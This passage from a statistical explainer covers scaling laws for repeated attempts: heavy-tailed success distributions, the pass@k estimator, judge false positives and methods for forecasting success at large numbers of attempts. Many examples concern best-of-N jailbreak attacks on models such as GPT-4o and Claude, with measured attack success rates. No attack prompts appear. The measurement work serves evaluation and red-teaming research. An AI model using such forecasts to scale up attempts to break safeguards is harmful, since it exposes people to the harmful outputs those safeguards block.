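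The theorems describe an idealised distribution of items, whereas a real test set has finitely many items and therefore a smallest nonzero p. With 128 items drawn from Beta(0.5, 1), the smallest p would typically be around 0.00006. The failure rate for those 128 items would start to fall exponentially somewhere beyond a few tens of thousands of attempts.

The theorems also don't cover low success rates, where much of the published evidence lies. For GPT-4o the fitted line starts at a success rate of 2.6%, and neither theorem explains why the points there should fall on the same line as the points near 90%. Whether they do depends on the whole distribution of p. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example the line is nearly straight, with the slope of −log(success) at 0.54 between 1 and 10 attempts, 0.53 between 10 and 100, and 0.51 between 100 and 1,000. The slope of the plain failure rate approaches 0.5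 from below, starting at 0.39. Other distributions with the same tail can produce curves that bend much more before they straighten. A uniform distribution from 0 to 0.01 has an eventual exponent of 1, but its failure rate is still 63% after 100 attempts.

### What "heavy-tailed" means here

Schaeffer and colleagues call the distribution of p heavy-tailed. The term usually describes quantities that can take enormous values, such as city sizes or insurance losses. Here p cannot exceed 1, but the number of attempts an item needs can be enormous.

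Let T be the number of attempts needed for the first success on a randomly chosen item. T exceeds N exactly when the first N attempts all fail, so P(T > N) is the failure rate at N, which is about C·Γ(b)·N^(−b). T therefore has the heavy tail of a Pareto distribution.

An item with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, so the mean of T is the average of 1/p over the items. The part of that average from p near zero is the integral of C·p^(b−2), which is infinite when b is 1 or less. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example, a model solves more than half the items within three attempts, but the mean number of attempts per item is infinite.

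In any test set where every p is above zero, the mean number of attempts needed is finite, but it is not very informative because one or two items dominate it. With b = 0.5, the hardest of m items typically needs around m² attempts, so the average over the set grows roughly in proportion to m, even though the added items come from the same source as the old ones.

Meir and colleagues worked out how this affects someone who takes problems one at a time and stays with each until the model solves it. If b is above 1, the number of problems solved grows in proportion to the total number of attempts. If b is below 1, it grows only as that total raised to the power b, because a very hard problem eventually uses up most of the attempts. At the exponent of 0.34 that they measured for a small Llama model on programming problems, ten times as many attempts would solve only about 2.2 times as many problems.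 They point out that the same mathematics describes particles that are repeatedly trapped for random lengths of time. When the mean trapping time is infinite, the particles spread more slowly than in ordinary diffusion.

The fitted constants a and b together set the typical waiting time T, and a small b means that waiting times are very unequal. If the empirical law held exactly at every N, the probability that T is at most N would be exp(−a·N^(−b)). *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to break programming problems into parts, shows that the logarithm of T would then follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. Its peak is at log(a)/b (the paper prints this with the wrong sign), and its width is proportional to 1/b. The peak is at about 26 attempts for the GPT-4o fit and about 400 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also has a wider spread.

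### Does the evidence fit?

The explanation makes two claims that data can check: individual items fail exponentially, and p has a power-law left tail.

The exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for the individual MATH problems and HarmBench requests are weaker confirmation of the first than they look. The researchers estimated each curve with a standard formula that uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes on an item. When N is well below the number of attempts, that formula gives something close to an exponential whatever order the successes came in, so the plots would look much the same if the attempts were correlated.

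The attack data have a further limitation because Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success. This leaves about one waiting time per request, which is not enough to determine the shape of a curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that "independent attempts" is not fully accurate for these data, because of the stopping rule and because the attempts ran in batches of 60, but they regard the effect as minor.

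The design of the experiments is the better reason to believe the first claim. At least for the mathematics problems, the design made the attempts independent, and the exponential follows from that independence by arithmetic.

The second claim rests on histograms of p. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a Kumaraswamy distribution fitted them well once they added a third parameter for the largest possible p. Without it, the distribution extends to 1, but the highest single-attempt success rates in many of the histograms were only around 0.01 or 0.1. The power-law exponents they fitted to the average curves ranged from 0.194 to 0.370 for the Pythia models and from 0.256 to 0.492 for the attacked models. If the laws continued indefinitely, all thirteen models would have an infinite mean waiting time.

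The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the only model whose average curve fell faster than a power law, and also the only one whose histogram had no left tail, as the theory requires. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, but Hughes and colleagues put the figure at 94% after human review, so the missing tail may be partly due to the judge.

With 10,000 attempts per item, however, an item with p = 0.00001 will usually show no successes, so the histograms can't distinguish it from an item with p = 0. The data can show that the density has the right shape down to about p = 0.0001, and how many items lie below that, but not how p is distributed among those items, which determine success beyond 10,000 attempts.

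The histogram and the average curve are also not separate pieces of evidence, because both come from the same success counts and, up to the number of attempts made, one can be calculated from the other. Schaeffer and colleagues use the histogram for a more demanding task. They fit the distribution of p and forecast the curve from it.

### An earlier model, and a rival

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived the power law from unequal items. Levi imagines a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with failure probabilities that vary across items according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. The Beta distribution in the worked example describes successes instead, which swaps the two parameters, so the exponent b is Levi's β, not α.

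Fitting this model to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave β of about 0.35 and α between 2 and 20. The corresponding distribution of p lies between Beta(0.35, 2) and Beta(0.35, 20), with an average between 15% and 1.7%. The exponent agrees well with the values that Schaeffer and colleagues later found for the larger Pythia models. Levi also multiplies the success rate by a constant, to allow for a plateau below 100%. The model then has three adjustable numbers, so a good fit to one smooth curve is not a severe test. Levi therefore also tried the model on a small image generator, counting an attempt as a success when the generator reproduced a training image closely enough. The predicted curves again agreed with the measured ones.

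The same paper notes that the failure rate is a Laplace transform of the distribution of difficulty, where an item's difficulty is measured by −log(1 − p). Inverting the transform would in principle recover the whole distribution from the curve, but it magnifies small errors enormously. Very different distributions of p can produce curves that are indistinguishable with realistic data.

Levi also offers a rival explanation that needs no differences between items. Suppose every item has the same failure probability q, but successive attempts resemble each other more and more, so that the i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent one. Levi found that this also matched the measured curves at large N. When κ = 1, the effective number of attempts is about log N + 0.58, and q raised to that power is proportional to N^(−log(1/q)), a power law. With q = 0.7 the exponent would be 0.36,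 the same as in the real data.

So we cannot tell from the average curve alone whether the items are unequal or the attempts are correlated. Other evidence favours unequal items. Brown and colleagues drew their attempts independently, so the thousandth could not depend on the ones before it. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, which would not happen if the items were identical. Levi presents the correlated version only as an effective description of the curves.

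### The same puzzle in psychology

Psychologists encountered this effect long before language models existed. People get faster at a task with practice, and for many years psychologists accepted a power law as the "law of practice". According to *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), averaging over participants had biased the early results, and an exponential described individual learners better.

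The same mathematics applies when people replace items and learning rates replace success rates. In *Spurious Power Laws of Learning and Forgetting*, Murre and Chessa (2009) analysed how averaging creates the effect. Their later paper, *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, proves it for people who differ only in how fast they learn. The proof leaves out sampling noise, which they note tends to make spurious power laws fit even better. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) extends the analysis and also covers individual curves that are themselves power functions.

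Psychology has full curves for individuals, which the data on attacks lack. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an experiment on the sense of balance, fitted a power function and an exponential to each participant's data, and the power function's error was on average 31% larger. When the researchers fitted each function to all 921 data points together, the difference practically vanished. They also cite an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people learning various skills, in which the exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases.

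Psychologists treat the power law as an artifact because they want to know how a person learns, and the average misleads them about that. Someone testing a language model often does want the average over the test set, and the power law describes that well. But the exponent then depends on both the model and the test set. Removing the hardest tenth of the items or using a different judge would change it. The law also wrongly predicts how many more attempts a particular unsolved problem will need.

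*On the time course of short-term forgetting* also mentions that a single person's forgetting could follow a power law if it depends on several memory traces that fade at different rates. Similarly, if one version of a prompt is drawn at random and then sampled repeatedly, even a single item's curve can fall much more slowly than an exponential.

### Why should p have such a tail?

A power law in N comes from a power law in the distribution of p near zero, but the theorems do not explain why p should be distributed this way.

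Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures. One is that people who build test sets deliberately choose items with a spread of difficulty, avoiding sets that are all too easy or all too hard. The other is that researchers are more likely to notice and write about a clean power law than a messy curve, because it is more interesting.

A spread of difficulty is surely part of the answer, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose p were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.00001 and 0.1, with as many items in each tenfold range as in the next. The success rate would then grow in proportion to log N over most of the corresponding range of N, and past that range the failure rate would fall exponentially. A power law requires the number of items to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold drop in p. The conjecture also fits attacks less well than mathematics, since people usually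 assemble harmful requests to cover many kinds of harm rather than many levels of difficulty.

A more specific possibility is that the success rate depends on the length of the task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of how models do on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, uses a null model in which a solution succeeds only if it contains no fatal mistake, and mistakes are equally likely at every point. The success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its success rate p on a task with t steps is 0.99^t.

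If task lengths are also exponentially distributed, which the study does not assume, the two exponentials combine into an exact power law for p. The exponent b is the average number of steps the model completes before a fatal mistake, divided by the average task length. With 100 steps before a mistake and tasks of 200 steps on average, b is 0.5, and p has the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution of the worked example. Halving the mistake rate would double b. This would explain why the exponent in the Pythia fits rises steadily from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest.

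With b = 0.37, however, this account predicts an average p of 27%, whereas the fitted law for the largest Pythia model starts at 1.6%. Giving every task a minimum length would bring the two closer but would add another assumption. According to the study, many Project Euler problems depend on one mathematical insight rather than a long chain of steps. It is also hard to see what the steps would be when a model refuses a harmful request.

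A Gumbel distribution arises when one takes the largest of many exponentially distributed quantities, so *DecompRL* suggests that each problem may have several hidden difficulties and be as hard as the worst of them. This explanation assumes most of what needs explaining, because a hidden difficulty that is exponentially distributed on the scale of log T already has a power-law tail on the scale of T. Taking the largest of several changes the constant a but not the exponent.

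*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies how training changes the tail in a simplified setting. A linear model learns to predict a number for each item, but the correct number is random, and more so for some items than for others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the correct number is close enough to the prediction. The randomness is therefore in the answer, whereas in repeated sampling it is in the model's output. Levi argues that this difference affects only the constants.

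An item can have a tiny p here because its answer varies widely or because the model has learned it badly. Each cause gives the distribution of p its own power-law tail, and the observed exponent is the smaller of the two. Training on more examples reduces the model's errors and raises the exponent until the randomness of the answers limits it. After that, more training lowers the failure rate by a constant factor but doesn't make it fall faster with N. Levi found this pattern in simulations and something similar in two tests on real data, one using images that people label inconsistently and the other using grade-school mathematics. Levi's model explains how a tail could shrink with training, but the remaining tail comes from Levi's choice to draw the items' randomness from a distribution that has one.

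## Collecting attempts and estimating success within the sampled range

If a tester makes n attempts at every item, the results give a direct estimate of the success rate at any number of attempts k up to n. The estimate requires no power law or other assumption about how p varies across items. Any forecast for a larger N starts from the same data, so mistakes in collecting them carry over to the forecast.

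### Which items, and how many

The number of items limits precision, and extra attempts at each item help little. Suppose 10% of a large population of items would remain unsolved after k attempts. An estimate from a random sample of 159 items, each tried k times, will typically be off by 2.4 percentage points, about a quarter of the failure rate. If the failure rate follows a power law with b = 0.4, unlimited attempts at the same 159 items would reduce the typical error only to 2.0 points. With 1,000 items and k attempts at each, the typical error would be below 1 point.

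Extra attempts help even less when the aim is to estimate the average single-attempt success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a correction from survey research, where people from one household tend to answer alike. Attempts at one item resemble each other because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen item, then n attempts at each item carry as much information about the average as

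n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at different items. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the mathematics data of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at one problem were worth about two attempts at different problems. Bay and Yearick therefore recommend about two attempts per item and as many items as the budget allows.

That advice is wrong for a forecast at large N. The 1/ρ ceiling applies to the average of p, but success at large N depends on the items with very small p. A forecaster needs many items to represent this left tail, and many attempts at each one to distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.0001.

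The tester should also fix the list of items in advance and keep those that never succeed. Biroli summarized attacks on a Llama model twice, once using all 100 requests and once leaving out 20, most of which had fewer than three successes. Leaving them out roughly doubled the typical single-attempt success rate, from about 6% to 13%.

### What counts as one attempt

An attempt has to be a complete new try at the item. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents, criticizes counting the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts. The share of tests that one program passes does not measure the chance that a second program would be correct.

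The sampling settings also have to stay the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because higher temperatures produce more varied outputs, which help when only one needs to be right. A curve that uses the best temperature for each number of attempts k combines several sampling procedures, so it doesn't correspond to a single distribution of the success probability p.

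Attempts at an item should also be independent, but outputs from the same altered prompt are not. When Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked once on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sent them again, the prompts worked 46% of the time, while the model's average single-attempt success rate under the fitted law is about 3%. Versions of a request evidently differ a great deal in how often they work. Biroli proves that the chance of all M outputs failing is at least as high when they come from one version as when each comes from a separately drawn version.

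Bay and Yearick prove a more general result for sessions of attempts that each have their own hidden success rate. If these rates average s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most 1 − (1 − s)^k, and equals it only if the rate is the same in every session. As with unequal items, this is because the failure probability is a convex function of the success rate.

Even a weak correlation between attempts matters when successes are rare. If the average success rate is 0.01, the correlation is 0.01, and the hidden rate follows a Beta distribution, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 50%, compared with 63% for independent attempts. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 9%, compared with 0.004% for independent attempts.

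Plain resampling of a fixed prompt seems to produce much less correlation than that. Bay and Yearick examined five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. After they removed the effect of differences between problems, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007, which would lower the 63% in the example to about 62%. But this is an average over all the problems, and the hardest ones produce too few successes to contribute much to it. The study also covers only one model with unchanged settings. Cached answers, reused random seeds or a provider's update to the model halfway through a run could still introduce dependence.

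### Estimating success from n attempts

The simplest way to measure success at k attempts is to make k attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success. Chen and colleagues use a larger number of attempts, n, to get a less noisy answer. If c of the n attempts at an item succeed, they estimate its success rate at k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

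Suppose an item has 2 successes in 5 attempts, and we want its success rate at k = 2. The five attempts form C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. The three failures form C(3, 2) = 3 pairs without a success, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 70%. At k = 4 the estimate is 100%, because any four of the five attempts include a success.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments. This is because any k independent attempts at an item include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the estimator averages over every group of k. Averaging the estimates over items gives the success rate for the test set.

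The numbers C(n, k) quickly become too large for a computer to handle directly. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, includes a short program that avoids them by multiplying the factors 1 − k/i for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, these factors are 1 − 2/4 and 1 − 2/5, and their product is 0.3, as before.

The program returns 100% whenever there are fewer than k failures. This is correct when k is no larger than n, but the formula does not apply to larger k. If someone asks for the chance of success within 1,000 attempts after making only 100, every item has fewer than 1,000 failures, so the program returns 100% for all of them, including items that never succeeded.

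The estimate is also least stable near k = n, where each item counts as either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem and reported success only up to k = 100.

The smaller the values of p that matter, the larger n should be. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, n attempts cannot distinguish between values of p below about 1/n. If an item has no successes in 1,000 attempts, any p up to about 0.003 is compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. Within 10,000 attempts, the item would almost certainly succeed at least once if p were 0.003, but would have only a 3% chance of doing so if p were 0.000003.

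### The plug-in error

Chen and colleagues show that the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which substitutes c/n for p in the single-item formula, is too low on average. This is again because of convexity, since underestimating p raises the estimated failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

For an item with p = 0.01 and n = 100, the true success rate at k = 100 is 63%, but the plug-in estimate averages 47%. In about 37% of such experiments the item has no successes, and both the plug-in formula and the unbiased estimator give 0. When the item has exactly one success, the unbiased estimator gives 100% and the plug-in formula gives 63%. The plug-in average is too low because, unlike the unbiased estimator's, its nonzero estimates aren't high enough to offset the zeros.

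The error becomes much worse beyond n. An item with c = 0 has an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts failure however large N becomes. In the Beta(0.5, 1) example from the previous section, 8.8% of items remain unsolved after 100 attempts. The formula predicts a plateau, with the same 8.8% still unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 0.9%.

### Judge errors grow with the number of attempts

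If a judge wrongly marks a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, an impossible item gets at least one false success in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| False-positive rate f | Impossible items marked as successes after 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

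A judge that wrongly accepts one failed output in a thousand (f = 0.001) is excellent for a test with one attempt per item, but after 1,000 attempts per item it marks 63% of the impossible items as successes. These errors also change the shape of the curve. No item's measured p can be lower than f, so the distribution of measured p has no left tail below f, and the measured failure rate falls exponentially beyond about 1/f attempts.

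Missed successes distort the curve's shape less. If a judge misses half of the real successes at random, every per-attempt success probability p is halved and the model needs twice as many attempts to reach the same measured success rate, but the exponent does not change. A judge that rejects every correct answer to a particular item distorts the shape more, because the measured success rate then levels off below 100%.

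Biroli's blind check covered 500 of the smaller Qwen model's 4 million outputs. It confirmed 14% of Granite Guardian's flags, 79% of the HarmBench classifier's, and 88% of the flags on which both judges agreed. The check counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful and excluded 37 unclear cases.

Granite's errors were most common on the hardest requests, where they matter most. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 clear cases that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, and its false flags made up about 1.4% of all outputs. At that rate, a request has a 76% chance of at least one false success within 100 attempts. The attack eventually succeeded on all 400 requests by Granite's labels, but it never succeeded on 39 of them when both judges had to agree.

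A single correction for false positives would not fix this. Biroli estimated a uniform false-positive rate of about 0.3% for Granite, well below Granite's false-positive rate on the hardest requests. Subtracting 0.3% from every request's measured success rate would still leave the hardest requests looking much easier than they are.

Both judges probably missed many harmful outputs too. Of 96 outputs that neither had flagged, 3 were harmful. If the same proportion held for all of the roughly 3.8 million outputs that neither judge flagged, both would have missed some 119,000 harmful outputs, compared with about 29,000 that at least one judge caught. This estimate rests on only three cases, but even at 1%, the low end of Biroli's confidence interval, the judges would have missed more harmful outputs than they caught.

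Before their manual review, Hughes and colleagues had their program ignore flagged answers that were very short or mostly repeated the request. These checks remove false successes but cannot find successes that were not flagged.

Without human review, f has to be far below 1/N. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless outputs, none of them flagged. Given Biroli's results, many of those outputs should come from the hardest items.

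### Stopping at the first success

Stopping attempts on a request once one succeeds saves a lot of money. Under the law fitted to GPT-4o, it takes less than a fifth of the outputs of a full run of 10,000 attempts per request. It also leaves people at most one flagged output per request to read.

In such a run, the share of items whose first success came within k attempts is still an unbiased estimate of the success rate at k, for every k up to n. This estimate is noisier than Chen and colleagues' because it uses only one run per item instead of averaging over many groups of attempts.

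The larger loss is information about p. If the first success comes at attempt T, the obvious estimate of p is 1/T, but for an item with p = 0.01 that estimate averages 0.047, because a few early successes produce very large estimates. With a full run of 10,000 attempts, the tester would see about 100 successes and know p to within about 10%.

Hughes and colleagues simulated further runs by reshuffling the recorded attempts, which biases the estimated chance of success upward. Each run stopped at its first success, so the success is always last in the record, and reshuffling can move it earlier but never later. If a request took 1,000 attempts, the reshuffled success is equally likely to land anywhere among them, so it has a 10% chance of falling within the first 100. For a request with p = 0.01, reshuffled records show a success within 100 attempts 85% of the time on average, while the true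 figure is 63%.

The bias shrinks as k approaches n, because reshuffling cannot change whether a request succeeded within the whole run. The curve therefore looks too flat near its end. If the true failure rate followed a power law with b = 0.4, the reshuffled curve would have an average exponent of about 0.26 over the last tenfold range of attempts. A forecast that continued this slope would be too low. Hughes and colleagues report this error for models with high success rates.

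They instead explain it by noting that requests that never succeeded within the run have no success to reshuffle, so the procedure in effect gives them p = 0. In a modified version, they set p to 1/T for the requests that succeeded. For the others, they drew p at random on a logarithmic scale between the smallest of those values and about a thirtieth of it. They chose the width of this range using a separate run on GPT-4o Mini.

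The change improved the text forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For image attacks, however, the revised forecasts overestimated the final success rate by 32 percentage points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the image requests to these two models had never succeeded, so the forecasts depended mainly on the guess about those requests.

### Giving hard items more attempts

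A less drastic way to save attempts is to move them from easy items to hard ones. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, always make the next attempt at the item with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the item with the fewest attempts, and any remaining ties at random. An item that succeeds early gets no more attempts until every other item has succeeded once.

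Choosing items according to their results might seem to bias the data, and it does bias simple averages such as c/n. It does not bias the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for given values of p. At each step, the rule chooses an item using only the results so far. The probability of that choice is therefore the same whatever the unknown values of p are. The attempt itself then contributes a factor of p if it succeeds and 1 − p if it fails. An item with s successes in t attempts contributes

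p^s · (1 − p)^(t − s)

times factors that do not involve p. This is the same expression as for a t fixed in advance, so the values that maximize the likelihood are the same too. Kazdan and colleagues use it to fit a beta-binomial model.

The same argument covers runs that stop at the first success, because that stopping rule also depends only on past results. A likelihood fit can therefore use the records of Hughes and colleagues without reshuffling them. Chen and colleagues' estimator, however, needs the number of attempts, n, to be fixed in advance. A tester using it can first make n attempts at every item, estimate success from those, and then allocate the remaining attempts adaptively.

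The argument also requires every attempt at an item to have the same p, which excludes retries that respond to earlier failures.

The rule helps most when a test set has many easy items and a few very hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues also found a gain in a simulation with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 64 items and 256 attempts in total, the forecast's typical error at 1,000 attempts fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. When most items are hard, the rule makes little difference because few items succeed early enough to free up attempts for the others.

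Once every other item has succeeded, the adaptive rule gives all the remaining attempts to an impossible item. These attempts help distinguish a real plateau from a group of very hard items. In another simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, half the items had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible. Equal allocation made the forecast too high, and the adaptive rule corrected it much faster as the budget grew. But if an item is impossible because its answer key is wrong, the extra attempts are wasted, so a cap on attempts per item is sensible.

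Kazdan and colleagues also derive an ideal allocation of attempts for a simpler estimator, assuming that the tester already knows every p. The number of attempts at an item should then be proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), which is largest at p = 1/(2N). For a forecast at N = 1,000, items with p near 0.0005 should get the most attempts, and an item with p = 0.000001 should get only about a fourteenth as many. Their practical rule does not reduce the number of attempts at items with such low p, because the tester cannot know which they are.

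On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the benefit of adaptive allocation from that of their fitting method, so the evidence for adaptive allocation alone comes from simulations.

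## Fitting the data and extrapolating to more attempts

Counting the successes in n attempts gives the success rate for up to n attempts. Extrapolating beyond n requires an assumption about either the shape of the average curve or how the single-attempt success rate p varies across items. Hughes and colleagues extend the average curve by assuming that it follows the empirical law. Later methods fit a distribution of p and calculate the curve from it.

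### A straight line on logarithmic axes

The empirical law is a straight line on a plot of log(−log(success rate)) against log N. The forecasting procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the success rate at values of N up to n, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
2. Take log(−log(success rate)) at each value.
3. Fit a straight line to these numbers against log N by least squares. Its slope is −b, and its height at N = 1 is log a.
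4. Put a and b into exp(−a·N^(−b)) to get the success rate at the larger N.

Hughes and colleagues did this for 100 simulated runs, averaged the forecasts and used their spread as an error bar. Every run reshuffled attempts at the same 159 requests, so the error bar doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of requests.

The forecasts used 1,000 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech, or 4.6 over all models and modalities. The forecasts were accurate for models that ended with low success rates and too low for models that ended with high ones. For text attacks on GPT-4o, the forecast was 5.0 points too low, which overestimated the share of requests still unbroken by nearly half (about 16% instead of 11%).

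Bends in the curve seem to explain little of this error. The "Law" column in the table below comes from drawing a line through the published text success rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts and extending it to 10,000. The "Power of N" column shows a different line, for a later comparison.

| Model | Measured, N = 100 | Measured, N = 1,000 | Law, N = 10,000 | Power of N, N = 10,000 | Measured, N = 10,000 |
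|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.3% | 113% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 109% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% | 112% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.2% | 95% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 94% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 50.8% | 79% | 49.7% |

The law misses by only 0.6 points on average. This test is easier than a real forecast because the published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts come from reshuffling complete records of up to 10,000 attempts, so they contain some information about later attempts. Still, the difference between 0.6 and 4.4 points suggests that most of the forecasting error came from cutting the records off at 1,000 attempts. Reshuffling a short record makes the end of the curve too flat, as the previous section explained.

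### Objections to the straight line

Kazdan and colleagues criticize this kind of regression partly because the points on the curve are not independent. If an item has some successes and some failures in n attempts, its estimated success rate at any one value of N determines its estimates at all the others, because they all depend on the same count of successes. Forty points on such a curve are therefore much weaker evidence than forty separate measurements, and the usual regression formula understates the uncertainty in b.

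The points also differ greatly in precision. For one item with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the estimate at N = 1 is typically off by 1 percentage point, and the estimate at N = 100 by 48 points. Ordinary least squares still gives them equal weight. Neither problem by itself pushes the forecast consistently up or down, but together they make it noisier than necessary and its error bar unreliable.

A more serious objection is that a power law may hold only at large N, while the line mostly fits small N. Suppose that from 10 attempts onward the failure rate is

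0.9·N^(−0.8) + 0.1·N^(−0.2)

The larger term shrinks quickly, so the eventual exponent is 0.2. But the failure rate is 20.6% at 10 attempts and 6.2% at 100, and a line through these two points has an exponent of 0.52. Extending this line to 10,000 attempts gives 0.6% of items still unsolved, but the true figure is 1.6%.

These objections apply to the method of Hughes and colleagues, but Kazdan and colleagues' experiments do not test that method. The equation Kazdan and colleagues print regresses −log(success rate) on log N, without the second logarithm. This makes the success rate a power of N, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by the same factor. GPT-4o's success rate rose by a factor of 1.51 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and another increase by that factor would take it to 112% at 10,000.

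The logarithm seems to be missing from the regression itself, not just from the printed formula. Kazdan and colleagues report that the regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before calculating errors. When a is positive, exp(−a·N^(−b)) is always below 100%, so a fit of the empirical law could not have produced those forecasts. The regression's poor results in their paper are therefore evidence against a line that neither Hughes and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues used.

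### Fitting a binned distribution of p

Schaeffer and colleagues start from individual items instead of the average curve. They choose a family of distributions for p, usually a Beta or Kumaraswamy distribution with a third parameter, θ, that sets the largest possible p. They then estimate each item's p as c/n, the share of its attempts that succeeded, and sort the items into bins.

The tester uses bins to handle items that never succeeded. For these items c/n is zero, where the density of a Beta distribution with α below 1 is infinite, so the tester cannot fit the density to these estimates directly. Instead, the tester counts them in the lowest bin, which runs from 0 to 1/n, and the fit only has to put about the right share of the distribution in that bin.

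If m_j items fall into bin j, and the chosen distribution gives that bin a probability of A_j, the best parameters are those that maximize

Σ m_j·log A_j

The success rate at any N is then one minus the average of (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution, and the parameter α gives the exponent b. The method assumes that attempts are independent and that the chosen family has the right shape for p below 1/n, where there is no information about individual items.

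In the first of two tests, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the method to all the available data and compared its exponents with those from a straight-line fit. The exponents agreed closely for the Pythia models on mathematics and less closely for attacks, probably because the attack on each request stopped at its first success. Both methods used the same complete data, so their agreement does not show that either can forecast.

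The other test used simulated data with a known exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues kept only some of the items and attempts and checked how well each method recovered the exponent. The binned fit had about a tenth of the straight line's relative error, and the binned fit remained accurate when the simulated distribution came from a different family than the fitted one. They describe this improvement as equivalent to using two to four orders of magnitude less computation. Such a large reduction is plausible because estimation errors shrink slowly as attempts are added. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many attempts.

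The abstract gives the saving without mentioning that it comes from simulations. Those simulations were built to follow a power law, and results were judged by the exponent rather than the success rate at some large N. On real data, the true exponent is unknown and may not be constant.

Kazdan and colleagues extended the binned fit to forecast success rates and found that it consistently underestimated success at large N on real data. They also simulated 10,000 items, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 100 attempts at each. The fitted distribution put too much weight near zero, which they attribute to the widths of the bins. In a smaller simulation, with 64 items and only four attempts at each, the binned fit's typical error at N = 1,000 was about 17 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for their own method. The binned method was designed for many more than four attempts per item, so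 the gap may be a different size in a normal test.

They also criticize the method's estimate of θ, which is (n + 1)/n times the highest success rate observed on any item. This formula resembles the best estimate of the maximum of a uniform distribution, but it isn't guaranteed to work well for a stretched Beta. Kazdan and colleagues derived a better estimate and still found that including θ did not improve forecasts, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had considered θ critical for fitting the histograms. The two findings are compatible, because θ mainly affects the easiest items and a forecast at large N depends on the hardest.

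### Fitting the counts directly

Kazdan and colleagues avoid both the bins and the estimates c/n by fitting the success counts themselves. Their beta-binomial model assumes that each item's p comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution and that attempts on an item are independent. The probability of s successes in t attempts on a randomly chosen item is then the binomial probability averaged over that distribution:

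P(s successes in t attempts) = C(t, s)·B(s + α, t − s + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(t, s) counts combinations, as before, and B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The tester calculates this probability for every item, adds up the logarithms and has a standard optimization program find the α and β that make the sum as large as possible. The forecast is one minus the probability that a random item fails N times in a row:

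success rate at N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

This method accounts for how much evidence each item provides. An item with 1 success in 5 attempts and an item with 20 in 100 have the same c/n, but the second constrains α and β much more. Items can also have different numbers of attempts, so a tester can combine the method with adaptive allocation.

With a fitted distribution, the estimated p can be above zero even for an item with no successes. If the fit gives the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution of the earlier example, an item that has failed its first 100 attempts still has about a 90% chance of succeeding by the 10,000th. The plug-in formula, which substitutes c/n for p, puts that chance at zero.

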